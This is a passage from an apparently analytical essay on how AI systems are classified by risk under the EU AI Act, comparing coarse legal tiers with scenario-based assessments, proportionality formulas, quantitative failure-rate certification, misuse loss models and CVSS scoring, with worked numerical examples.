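appliedAI expects the opposite of risk hacking. It assumes that companies that can't tell which tier applies will more often choose high-risk, to avoid trouble later. This too is a prediction, and it comes from an organisation that wanted lawmakers to narrow the high-risk tier.

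Both predictions could be right, depending on how often authorities check. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its system is high-risk. Meeting the requirements would cost €200,000, while wrongly choosing the lower tier would cost €2 million in fines and lost sales if an authority found out. If the authority checks 5 per cent of such systems, the expected cost of choosing the lower tier is 0.3 × 0.05 × €2 million, or €30,000, so the lower tier is cheaper. If it checks half of them, the expected cost rises to €300,000 and the firm should choose the higher tier. The two options cost the same when the authority checks one system in three.

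The tier that firms choose when in doubt affects both the number and kind of mistakes. Suppose ten of appliedAI's 42 unclear systems were high-risk. If every firm in doubt chose the higher tier, 32 of the 106 systems would be over-classified and none under-classified. If they all chose the lower tier, only ten systems would be misclassified. The overall error rate would be lower, but those systems' users and applicants would lose protections that the law meant them to have.

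Some firms will instead avoid using AI. appliedAI says that vendors were already describing customers as very reluctant to use AI if there was any chance that it was high-risk. A hospital or employer that gives up on a useful system because nobody can tell which tier it belongs to loses the system's benefits. A count of misclassified systems would not include this loss because the system is not in use.

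### Whether tiers predict harm

None of these studies tests whether systems in higher tiers do more harm than systems in lower ones. That would require records of harm, just as researchers used records of defaults to check credit ratings. No study appears to have done this for AI tiers, although one dataset comes fairly close.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups about 265,000 news reports of harm from AI into 54,386 incidents. For 2,285 of these incidents, a language model proposed labels, including one of the Act's four tiers. Two experts reviewed each one, and a third settled disagreements. The experts' agreement on the labels was fairly good, at 0.74.

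The researchers then tested how well language models could reproduce the experts' labels. Five versions matched the tier for only 50 to 54 per cent of incidents, though they were right more than 90 per cent of the time about whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Training on labelled examples raised one model's score on tiers from 51 to 54 per cent and lowered another's from 53 to 51. The tier seems to be much harder to recognise from a news report than other facts about the incident. Zhang and colleagues used the model that scored 54 per cent to label the full dataset, so the dataset's tiers are too unreliable to test whether tiers predict harm. They also say the labels aren't legal judgments.

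Even perfect labels wouldn't settle how often systems are put in the wrong tier, because the experts chose a tier after reading what went wrong. Someone who has just read that a chatbot contributed to a death may give it a higher tier than they would have before. The tiers would then match the harm partly because the experts already knew about it.

The dataset also doesn't include the number of systems in each tier. Suppose the news reported 200 incidents with high-risk systems and 400 with minimal-risk ones. The minimal-risk tier would look more dangerous, but if there were 10,000 high-risk systems and 100,000 minimal-risk ones, there would be 2 incidents per 100 high-risk systems and only 0.4 per 100 minimal-risk ones. Differences in how heavily people used the systems could change the comparison again.

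News reports are also a biased sample. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of research based on public incidents. An unfair ranking by a hiring tool is usually harder to notice and report than a self-driving car crash, so incident counts would make hiring tools, one of the main uses on the high-risk list, look safer than they are.

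A proper test would start with a sample of systems from every tier, classified before anyone knew what harm they would do. Researchers would record how much people used each system and look for harm in the same way in every tier, for example through audits, instead of waiting for complaints. If 1 per cent of high-risk systems and 0.2 per cent of minimal-risk ones caused serious harm in a year, the study would need about 1,500 systems in each of those two tiers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

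The Act will make this test harder because high-risk systems will have to meet requirements meant to make them safer. If the requirements work well, these systems could cause no more harm than others, and the tier would seem not to predict harm, even though lawmakers had chosen the right systems to regulate.

The best time to measure the original difference is therefore before December 2027, while providers of hiring tools and emergency call systems don't yet have to comply. After that, researchers could study the effect of the requirements by comparing new systems with similar ones that are exempt because they were already on the market. They would have to account for the exempt systems being older.

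## Rating each scenario instead of the whole system

Even if a tier predicted harm well, a call centre couldn't learn from it how its software was likely to cause harm, or what to do about it. An alternative is to describe the ways a system can do harm in a particular context of use and rate each one.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, set out this approach for industries such as nuclear power. They say that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s therefore comes with a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

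R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The table gives an invented list for one call centre over a year. It assumes that at most one of the three scenarios happens.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks one caller too low and nobody notices | 10% | 1 | 12.1% |
| The tool fails for a night | 2% | 3 | 2.1% |
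| A faulty update goes unnoticed for a week | 0.1% | 20 | 0.1% |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting it against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

The expected number of deaths is 0.18 a year. A second centre with an 18 per cent chance of one death, and no chance of more, has the same expected number. The second centre is more likely to have a death, but only the first could have twenty. Kaplan and Garrick therefore find it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence". They argue that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk.

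The two centres also need different safeguards. The first should have a backup for when the tool fails and a way to reverse a bad update. The second would gain more from having dispatchers listen to calls. Labelling both centres "high risk" leaves out the information needed to choose safeguards for each.

Kaplan and Garrick also warn that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man would have said that reaching into his mailbox was safe because he didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, a provider may know how often its tool misunderstands callers but not how many dispatchers are on duty, while the call centre knows the reverse. They could rate the same scenario very differently until they shared what they knew.

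### What makes up a scenario

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the EU AI Act's four risk tiers but assigning them to a system in a particular scenario, so the same software could be minimal-risk in one scenario and high-risk in another. They wrote while the Act was still a draft.

The method draws on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and on later work that extended the panel's approach. It divides a risk into four determinants. For a flood, the hazard might be heavy rain, the exposure might be the houses in the flood's path, the vulnerability might be a lack of flood barriers, and the response would be what people already do to limit the damage.

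For AI, the hazard could be biased training data or a mistake in the code. Exposure covers the people, property and rights that the system could affect. Vulnerability covers whatever makes those people easier to harm, such as poverty, illness or a lack of human oversight. The response includes existing laws and safeguards.

Each part has its own causes, or drivers, which can combine in three ways:

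- They can add up. A coding mistake and careless supervision may arise separately and both increase the risk.
- They can compound, producing an effect together. Unrepresentative data does more damage in a model that has learned its training examples too closely.
- They can cascade, with one setting off another. If nobody understands how a model works, its behaviour becomes hard to predict, which makes it hard to manage.

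Novelli and colleagues also consider how a system's risks interact with risks from outside it. If software misdiagnoses skin cancer and the law doesn't specify who is liable, the patient is worse off than either problem alone would leave them. They also include the risks of regulation, such as losing a system's benefits by banning it.

This approach describes the two call centres introduced at the beginning much better than the Act's list does. Suppose the sorting tool often misunderstands callers with strong accents, and some of those callers also struggle to explain an emergency in a second language. For them, the hazard and the vulnerability compound each other. A dispatcher who hears every call is part of the response, so the centre with dispatchers can get a lower rating, which the Act doesn't allow.

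### From a scenario to a tier

Novelli and colleagues next turn the scenario into a likelihood, which depends on the hazards and the response, and a severity, which depends on the hazards, the exposure and the vulnerability. They don't give a rule for calculating either figure from these drivers, so two assessors could agree on the whole description and still choose different figures. A risk matrix then combines the likelihood and severity into a tier.

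| Severity | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

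The first column is alarming because in it, a 19 per cent chance of a major harm counts as only "limited" risk, a tier that mostly carries transparency duties, and a 19 per cent chance of a serious harm counts as minimal risk. Nearly every catastrophe that regulators worry about has a probability far below 20 per cent, so it could rank no higher than limited in this matrix.

The matrix also moves a system straight from minimal to high risk, skipping limited, when the likelihood of a serious harm rises from 19 to 21 per cent. Its provider would go from almost no duties to the full set. Cox's conditions for a sensible matrix were meant to prevent such jumps.

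The matrix doesn't specify whether the likelihood covers one use or a year of use. In the earlier example, 0.1 per cent of calls led to a fatal or similarly severe harm if staff caught half of the tool's mistakes, and 0.02 per cent did if they caught nine in ten. Suppose this harm counts as major and each centre takes 1,200 calls a year.

| Call centre | Likelihood per call | Tier | Likelihood per year | Tier |
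|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff catch half of the mistakes | 0.1% | Limited | 70% | Unacceptable |
| Staff catch nine in ten | 0.02% | Limited | 21% | High |

If risk is measured per call, the scenario analysis finds a fivefold difference between the centres, but the matrix gives both the same rating, which is another case of range compression. If risk is measured per year, the tool would be banned at one centre and allowed at the other. A busy centre could then have its tool banned just because it answers more calls.

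Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in some cells differently, and the matrix is probably best read as an illustration. Narrower bands at the low end would fix its worst flaw, for example by separating probabilities of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a million. An assessor would then need evidence about very small probabilities, which is much harder to get than a judgement that something is unlikely.

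### The proportionality test

The tier from the matrix is provisional. Novelli and colleagues check it with a formula adapted from Robert Alexy, a legal theorist known for his work on how courts weigh one right against another. The formula compares the good that an AI system does with the rights it endangers:

W = (I × W_x) / (C × W_y)

Suppose the police want software that sorts people by physical characteristics. I is how much the duties attached to a tier would interfere with the software's benefit, public safety, and W_x is the general importance of public safety. C is how important it is to protect a competing right, such as privacy, in this scenario, and W_y is the general importance of that right.

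Each of the four inputs has a value of 1, 2, 4 or 16. For I, a minimal-risk tier counts as 1, limited as 2, high as 4 and unacceptable as 16, because a ban interferes most. For the other three inputs, the values run from light to major. Novelli and colleagues accept a tier if W is between 1 and 4. A higher score means the tier is too strict for the right it protects, and a lower score means it is too lax. They suggest this range as reasonable but don't derive it.

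Both of their worked examples set C at 8, but the scale, which uses powers of two, skips that value. The 8 may be left over from a version with another step. Replacing it with the nearest permitted values changes one of the results.

| Example | With C = 8 | With C = 4 | With C = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16 × 4) / (C × 2) | 4, accepted | 8, too strict | 2, accepted |
| (4 × 4) / (C × 16) | 1/8, too lax | 1/4, too lax | 1/16, too lax |

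The second example has a further problem, which is that no tier passes when C is 8. The high-risk tier is too lax. A ban, the strictest tier, raises I to 16, but the score is 64/128, or one half, which is still too lax. With C at 4, a ban scores exactly 1 and passes.

### Software that predicts reoffending

Novelli and colleagues' main case is software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. The draft Act they used would have banned it, but the final Act bans such predictions only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits.

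The hazards include outdated or incomplete data, a model that nobody can inspect, and software that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. If these compound, the software may consistently give some ethnic groups scores that are too high. The risk is lower if the process is transparent enough for people to notice and correct bad data.

The risk falls mainly on defendants and on principles such as equality and the right to a defence. These principles can conflict. Software that ignores personal circumstances to treat everyone alike will also ignore a defendant's efforts at rehabilitation. Poverty and poor education make some defendants more vulnerable, and so do judges and lawyers who don't understand the software well enough to question it. The response could include human oversight, checks for bias and a rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

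This is a useful account of what could go wrong, and a court could act on it by training judges or removing the postcode. But Novelli and colleagues don't show how the scenario leads to a tier. They give no likelihood or severity for it and assume that the matrix returns "unacceptable".

They then compare public safety with the principle that people should be punished only for what they are guilty of, setting I at 16 and the other three values at 4. The score is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4), or 4, so they accept the tier. They call 16 the value for the high-risk category, although their scale gives that category 4. They may only have written the wrong name, since they had just assumed that the software was in the unacceptable tier. The table gives recalculated scores for every tier, including the scores if the principle of guilt has a general importance of 2 instead of 4.

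| Tier | I | Score if guilt has importance 4 | Score if guilt has importance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 16 | 4, accepted | 8, too strict |
| High | 4 | 1, accepted | 2, accepted |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5, too lax | 1, accepted |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25, too lax | 0.5, too lax |

With the original values, both a ban and the high-risk tier pass the test, so the test doesn't determine whether courts may use the software at all. Correcting 16 to 4 makes the ban fail. The high-risk tier still passes, but so does the limited tier, whose duties are far lighter.

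A tie-break would help. Gasiola and colleagues suggest a similar balance, weighing a system's expected harm and benefits against the harm that regulation would prevent and the cost of regulation. They read the Act as placing a system in the lowest tier that keeps the balanced risk acceptable. If an accepted score counts as acceptable, the system would fall in the high-risk tier in the first case and the limited tier in the second. The tier would still depend on whether somebody rated a principle of criminal law as 4 or 2.

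Novelli and colleagues say that nobody can fix binding numbers for fundamental rights in advance, and that they use numbers mainly for clarity. An assessor could compare the values in words instead. That would better reflect how rough the judgements are, but it would lose the formula's main advantage, which is that other people can check the result.

### Cost and consistency

Novelli and colleagues concede that their method could complicate the Act and, in the short run, discourage firms from using AI or investing in it. They suggest that the EU list the main risk drivers for each area of use, that firms automate part of the work, and that regulators start with a few deployers of lower-risk systems. In the long run, they expect firms to save money because fewer systems would be subject to unnecessary duties.

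A list of drivers seems feasible. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* identifies 40 distinct sources of risk behind 44 of the Act's requirements, merged from 107 labels that four people proposed. An assessor could start from a list like this but would still have to estimate how likely each source was to cause harm at a particular call centre, which is the expensive part. Gasiola and colleagues point out that measuring probability can mean analysing user logs, running simulations and tracing harms long after the system's output, and that small firms would struggle most with the cost. Novelli and colleagues don't estimate the savings to set against this cost.

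Consistency across countries is a harder problem because national authorities would build the scenarios and apply the test, so the same system could end up in different tiers in France and Poland. Novelli and colleagues reply that differences in context justify some differences in treatment. The Commission would set the main drivers and the general importance of each principle, and the Court of Justice would have final authority.

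This reply works when the circumstances differ, but it doesn't deal with two authorities judging the same circumstances differently. Even if the Commission fixed W_x and W_y, each authority would still choose C. In the reoffending case, an authority that set C at 4 could accept a ban, while one that set it at 2 would have to reject it. The Court could eventually correct one of them, but firms might wait years for the judgment.

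They also admit that detailed rules may give firms too little guidance, and that broad areas of use make systems easier to approve and monitor. They would therefore keep the Act's areas and attach drivers to each one. They consider this the least practical of three uses for their method. The other two are letting a deployer show that a listed system poses no significant risk, and helping with the risk management that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

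The final Act left little room for the second use, because the exemption from the high-risk tier depends on the system's task. The third use is more promising, because a provider has to identify and reduce the risks of a high-risk system anyway, and a set of scenarios is a sensible way to do it. Mistakes in the matrix would also matter less, since they would affect the order in which the provider dealt with problems and not whether the law applied.

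### Scenario-based assessments so far

Developers of AI safety methods have moved towards the same approach. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as two connected tasks: tracing how a hazard leads to harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. Together, these tasks answer essentially the same three questions as Kaplan and Garrick's. The paper reviews established techniques for doing this, including fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

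Few researchers have reported using scenarios to assess AI under the Act. The closest example is *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which ran each of eight online tools on six invented cases, producing 48 reports. These tools ask a firm questions about its system and report how the Act applies. The cases included software that reads workers' emotions, a tool that ranks job candidates, a customer service chatbot, a spam filter and a system built only for scientific research.

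The researchers chose each case to represent a different branch of the Act and translated the facts into answers for each tool themselves. This is a good way to compare the tools under equal conditions, but a busy manager might describe the same system differently and get a different report. The 339 scenarios that Davvetas and colleagues used to test a language model have a similar limit, because in both studies a scenario is a short description of a system whose legal category the researchers had in mind from the start. Neither study estimates how likely the system is to hurt someone.

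No published assessment seems to apply the method of Novelli and colleagues to a system in use and compare the result with the system's legal tier. Several teams could do this for the same call centre without waiting for an accident. If they listed similar scenarios and rated them similarly, the method would look much more practical. If their ratings ranged from minimal to unacceptable, the Act's cruder list would be easier to defend.

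### Scenarios that nobody thought of

In the 1970s, critics of a large American study of nuclear reactor accidents complained that no list of scenarios could be complete. They worried less about the accidents on the list than about the ones the analysts had missed. Kaplan and Garrick consider this a fair point about risk analysis but a bad reason to reject reactors, because any alternative also has risks that nobody has thought of.

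They suggest adding an entry called "other" for everything missing from the list. Analysts can then estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet, since they would have listed anything that had.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted accidents happen, on average, once every ten years or once every thousand years. The probability of twenty years without one is about 14 per cent at the higher rate and 98 per cent at the lower rate. By Bayes' theorem, after twenty years without an unlisted accident, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50 per cent to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.98), or about 12 per cent. After one year without one, it falls only to about 48 per cent.

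AI systems are usually closer to the second case. A provider may replace the model before it has a long record, and the new model may fail in new ways. Twenty call centres that each use the tool for a year could pool their experience, as operators of similar power plants do, but only if they use it in similar ways and report what goes wrong. The calculation also covers only how often unlisted accidents happen, not how bad they would be, which is the third part of the triplet.

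Listing every scenario is even harder for general assistants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address systems with narrow tasks. Novelli and colleagues argue that scenarios are the only way to avoid treating all general-purpose AI alike. They may be right about a deployer that knows its recruiters use the assistant to screen applications, but the provider can't foresee every use.

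Paz doubts that more detailed assessment can solve this, because firms and users change their behaviour in response to the rules. A firm might split a product into parts that each look harmless, or leave a risky task to its customers. The harm then moves somewhere the original assessment didn't cover. Paz proposes that regulators simulate such reactions before they adopt a rule and revise the rule afterwards. Paz doesn't measure how often this happens, but the incentive would clearly exist under a scenario system too, because a firm that writes its own list can leave out the scenario that would cost it most.

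A broad label can help with failures nobody predicted. If a call-sorting tool is labelled high-risk, its provider has to build in record-keeping and human oversight, which can help even when a fault is on nobody's list. A firm that adds safeguards only for its highest-rated scenarios has less protection against failures it didn't predict.

### The case for coarse categories

The best argument for coarse tiers is that people can understand the rules and apply them in advance. Its defenders accept that the tiers misclassify some systems, but say this benefit outweighs the errors.

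The provider of a hiring tool can look up the tool's tier while still designing it, but a scenario rating might depend on customers the provider doesn't have yet.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as "drive safely", leaves the details until someone applies it to a particular case. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more for people to interpret and for officials to apply. People are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

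Suppose a list of high-risk uses costs €20 million to write and €5,000 per system to apply, while a scenario method costs €2 million to write and €50,000 per system to apply. For 100 systems, the scenario method is cheaper, at €7 million compared with €20.5 million. For 10,000 systems, the list costs €70 million and the scenario method €502 million. At that scale, the list would be the better choice unless its additional errors caused more than about €43,000 of damage per system.

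Coarse rules also make errors easier to find and correct. If the list wrongly includes a harmless kind of software, every provider of that software has the same complaint, and the Commission can remove the entry for all. An error in a scenario assessment affects one firm, and nobody else may ever see it. The public can use a list too. A rejected job applicant can look up whether hiring tools are high-risk, but would have little chance of checking an employer's estimate that unfair rejection is 15 per cent likely.

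Finally, a more detailed method is more accurate only if people apply it well. Each additional judgement is another opportunity for an honest or self-serving mistake. A tier that ignores half of the relevant factors may still be more accurate than a detailed assessment by someone who is guessing, or who saves €200,000 by underestimating the risk.

This is a strong argument for simple rules, but the EU's rules are not very simple. Schnitzer and colleagues call applying them "far from straightforward", and in a test by Hanif and colleagues, participants got about a third of the clear cases wrong. So firms get the errors of coarse categories without all the predictability that was supposed to justify them. This is a better reason to make the list clearer than to switch to scenarios, because someone who can't tell whether a product is on a list will probably find it even harder to estimate how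 its hazards compound.

The argument is also weaker for general assistants, because their tier is harder to predict and the errors are larger.

Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether officials settle its content before or after people act. A regulator could therefore use scenarios to write a more detailed rule in advance, rather than choose between a crude list and an open-ended assessment. It might publish one set of duties for call centres where a dispatcher hears every call, and a stricter set for those where the software alone decides who waits. A call centre could read this rule before buying the tool, and the rule would reflect one of the facts that matter most to the risk. However, the regulator would have to write such rules for many kinds of use, and inspectors would have to check that dispatchers were still hearing every call a year later.

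## Measuring risk on a continuous scale

Even a detailed rule for call centres has to set the level of risk that triggers the stricter duties. An assessor could estimate each centre's risk as a number and assign the centre to a category only when someone has to make a decision.

A useful estimate specifies the harm and the period, and gives a range as well as a best guess, such as "one death every ten years, but possibly one every three or one every thirty". *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at between 25 and 50 per cent, instead of at 40 per cent. It also discusses reporting how strong the knowledge behind an estimate is, so that a decision-maker can choose to collect more data first.

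The uncertainty range around a risk score can change the decision. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. Suppose the 95 per cent range runs from half the score to double it, or 0.09 to 0.36. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, a common choice for positive quantities, there is about an 18 per cent chance that the true figure is over the limit.

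*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sorts trends in AI harm by drawing random values from the range around each estimate and counting how often each category comes up, so the classification reflects the uncertainty in the estimates. One possible result is "Unclassifiable". Legal tiers have no such category, although it would have been accurate for many of the systems that people struggled to classify.

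*R-BED* (2026) builds the estimate from three parts: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure causes harm despite the safeguards, and the severity of the harm. Each part describes one set-up, and different companies can supply different parts. For example, the provider can test for failures, and the call centre can count how many its staff catch. *R-BED* also allows for harm without a failure, as when a hiring tool correctly applies an employer's unfair criteria.

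### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes testing AI systems against a numerical limit, as aviation authorities do with flight controls. A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions that the test must cover. The developer then has to show that the system stays within the limit. The test does not require access to the model's internals.

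Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or scratches on the lens.
2. Run the system on each copy and record the confidence score of the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
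4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer's score past a set level.
5. Repeat this for a random sample of images, average the results, and add a margin of error using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

The fitted curve lets the developer estimate the rate of failures that never occurred in testing. Suppose the wrong answer's score averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails if the score passes 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts the chance of passing it at about one in a billion. The developer could calculate this from a thousand altered copies, but couldn't use them to check whether the real scores still follow the curve that far from the average.

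Levy and Perl report good results where the method could be checked. In one test with random typing errors, it estimated that a language model's answers were stable 94.44 and 93.94 per cent of the time, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 and 93.84. This accuracy is encouraging because scores for this kind of text often fail the check for normality, but the formal guarantee doesn't hold when they do. An error of 0.1 percentage points matters little when about 6 per cent of answers change. It would be far too large for the braking example, which takes its limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation, because 0.1 percentage points is a million times one in a billion.

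The margin of error is an even bigger obstacle. To get a margin of t with 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

images. A margin of 1 per cent takes about 23,000 images, which is feasible. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10^18, or 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. A direct test in which the system never failed would need only about 4.6 billion images. Someone would also have to convert failures per image into failures per hour, for a camera that might take 100,000 images in that time.

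The braking example contains no measured results, and the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfairness or conditions outside the tested range. The method seems more practical for limits such as one failure in a hundred. Even for those limits, its main value may be that the authority has to state publicly how much failure it will accept.

### Estimating losses from misuse

Misuse is harder to test because it depends on what criminals decide to do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. For each they estimated

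expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers first used case studies and reports on past attacks to estimate the loss from attacks made with little or no AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, two security tests.

Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached took part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The experts worked on only one risk model, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, because it required up to 50 such estimates from each person. For the other eight risk models, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude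 Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same approach and aims to extend it to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two the loss fell, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some very expensive attacks. Losses were higher still for a system that can solve all the test tasks, and those results are probably more relevant now because AI has improved a great deal since October 2025.

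For ransomware, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the language model did, in places more than ten times larger. Their probability estimates agreed to within 6 per cent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these gaps. If one person's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 70 per cent below another's, the estimated loss is 37 times smaller.

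Even the ranges from human experts are only opinions. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They publish them so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is useful because labels can hide this. If one person calls a system "high risk" and another calls it "limited risk", they may never discover that they differ only about how many criminals will try.

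### A number that ignores context

A number can leave out context just as a tier can. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its main figure, the base score, comes from eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much the flaw could harm the confidentiality of data. As *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains, each score also has a label: Low up to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9, High up to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0.

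The base score is meant to be the same everywhere, so a flaw that lets an attacker crash a web server gets the same score at a cooking website as at a call centre. Users can then adjust the score to their own environment, for instance by raising it for a system that has to stay available.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Their published data file, *CVSS*, shows that 108 worked in places that mainly used the base score unadjusted, while 51 worked in places that adjusted it for their own environment. Yet 97 thought people should make that adjustment. 110 said their workplace used CVSS to assess risk, although FIRST, the organisation that maintains it, says it measures only severity.

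The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes base scores and offers a calculator for adjusting them to context. Its staff could hardly make those adjustments themselves, since they don't know what each organisation uses the software for. As a result, the score without context is the easiest to find. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Christopher Turner, an adviser to the NVD programme, calls relying only on the base metrics "simply incorrect". People would probably rely on an unadjusted AI risk score too if the provider published one figure and left every deployer to adjust it.

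Precise scores also don't mean that people agree. The table shows how many people arrived at each label after reading the same description of a flaw.

| Flaw | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users can upload files containing malicious code | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 |
| A malicious PDF can take over the reader's program | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 |
| A website's session cookie lacks a protective setting | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 |

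Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the flaws again, and 68 per cent of them gave at least one a different label. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts already argued about, so ordinary disagreement is probably smaller. But the flaws included some of the most common types. A score of 6.8 is far more precise than these raters' judgments were. Even so, 157 of the 196 found CVSS helpful for assessing flaws.

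### The limits of measurement

Data is often scarcest for the harms that worry regulators most. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that this is why researchers studying biological and similar weapons usually test how much a model helps people with relevant tasks, instead of estimating the probability of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets out a formula for expected deaths from such attacks but gives a figure only for the probability of completing every step, not for how many people would try or how many would die. Even for ordinary cybercrime, Touzet and colleagues report a serious lack of data on rare but costly incidents, because many victims don't disclose them.

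A measurement can also go out of date. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A certificate based on one set of phrasings would therefore be weak evidence of how a model responds to others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that, with AI agents, attackers work to make past rates of harm a poor guide to future rates, and may suppress the logs that would reveal the harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), language models can also fail in ways that hide the error.

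Harms to rights are difficult to put on any scale. Gasiola and colleagues note that a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and that even property can be worth more to its owner than to a buyer. The ranking of harms they propose could be pieced together from court judgments that put one right above another. *R-BED* instead measures each kind of harm in its own unit, such as hours of outage or people affected, and doesn't claim that every harm has a price. A regulator could set a separate limit for each kind without deciding how many unfair rejections equal a death.

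The oil and gas industry has used quantitative risk assessment for years, with some bad results. According to JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments*, a refinery has a fire or explosion about once every ten years, which is orders of magnitude more often than intended. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 170, the assessment relied on historical data that didn't reflect how the refinery ran. It also underestimated human and organisational mistakes. A call centre could make a similar error by measuring its software carefully but assuming that the night shift is fully staffed.

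JPT selects failures and leaves out the assessments that were roughly right, so this record can't show how reliable the method is overall. It does show one advantage of numerical estimates: experience can contradict them. If an assessment predicts one fire in a thousand years and two happen in a decade, the assessment is clearly flawed. The label "high risk" doesn't specify a frequency, so even a fire every year at a refinery wouldn't contradict it.

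### Why thresholds return

A duty either applies or doesn't, so someone has to set a threshold on the risk score. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows this for decisions such as whether to order a medical test, and the same reasoning applies to regulation.

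Suppose a regulator can require an audit. Auditing a system that didn't need it wastes A, and failing to audit one that did need it costs B. If the probability that the system needs an audit is p, the regulator should require one when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

p > A / (A + B)

Suppose an unnecessary audit costs €20,000, while missing a necessary one costs €180,000 for a hiring tool and €1,980,000 for a tool that sorts emergency calls. The threshold for an audit is then a 10 per cent probability that it is needed for the hiring tool, and 1 per cent for the emergency-call tool. A 5 per cent probability would lead to an audit at the call centre but not at the recruiters' office. If audits cost €5,000 each, the thresholds would fall to about 2.7 and 0.25 per cent, and the regulator could change them without measuring any system again. *CENTRY* proposes continually updating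 the probability estimates as well, using ratings of a system's data, hardware and models.

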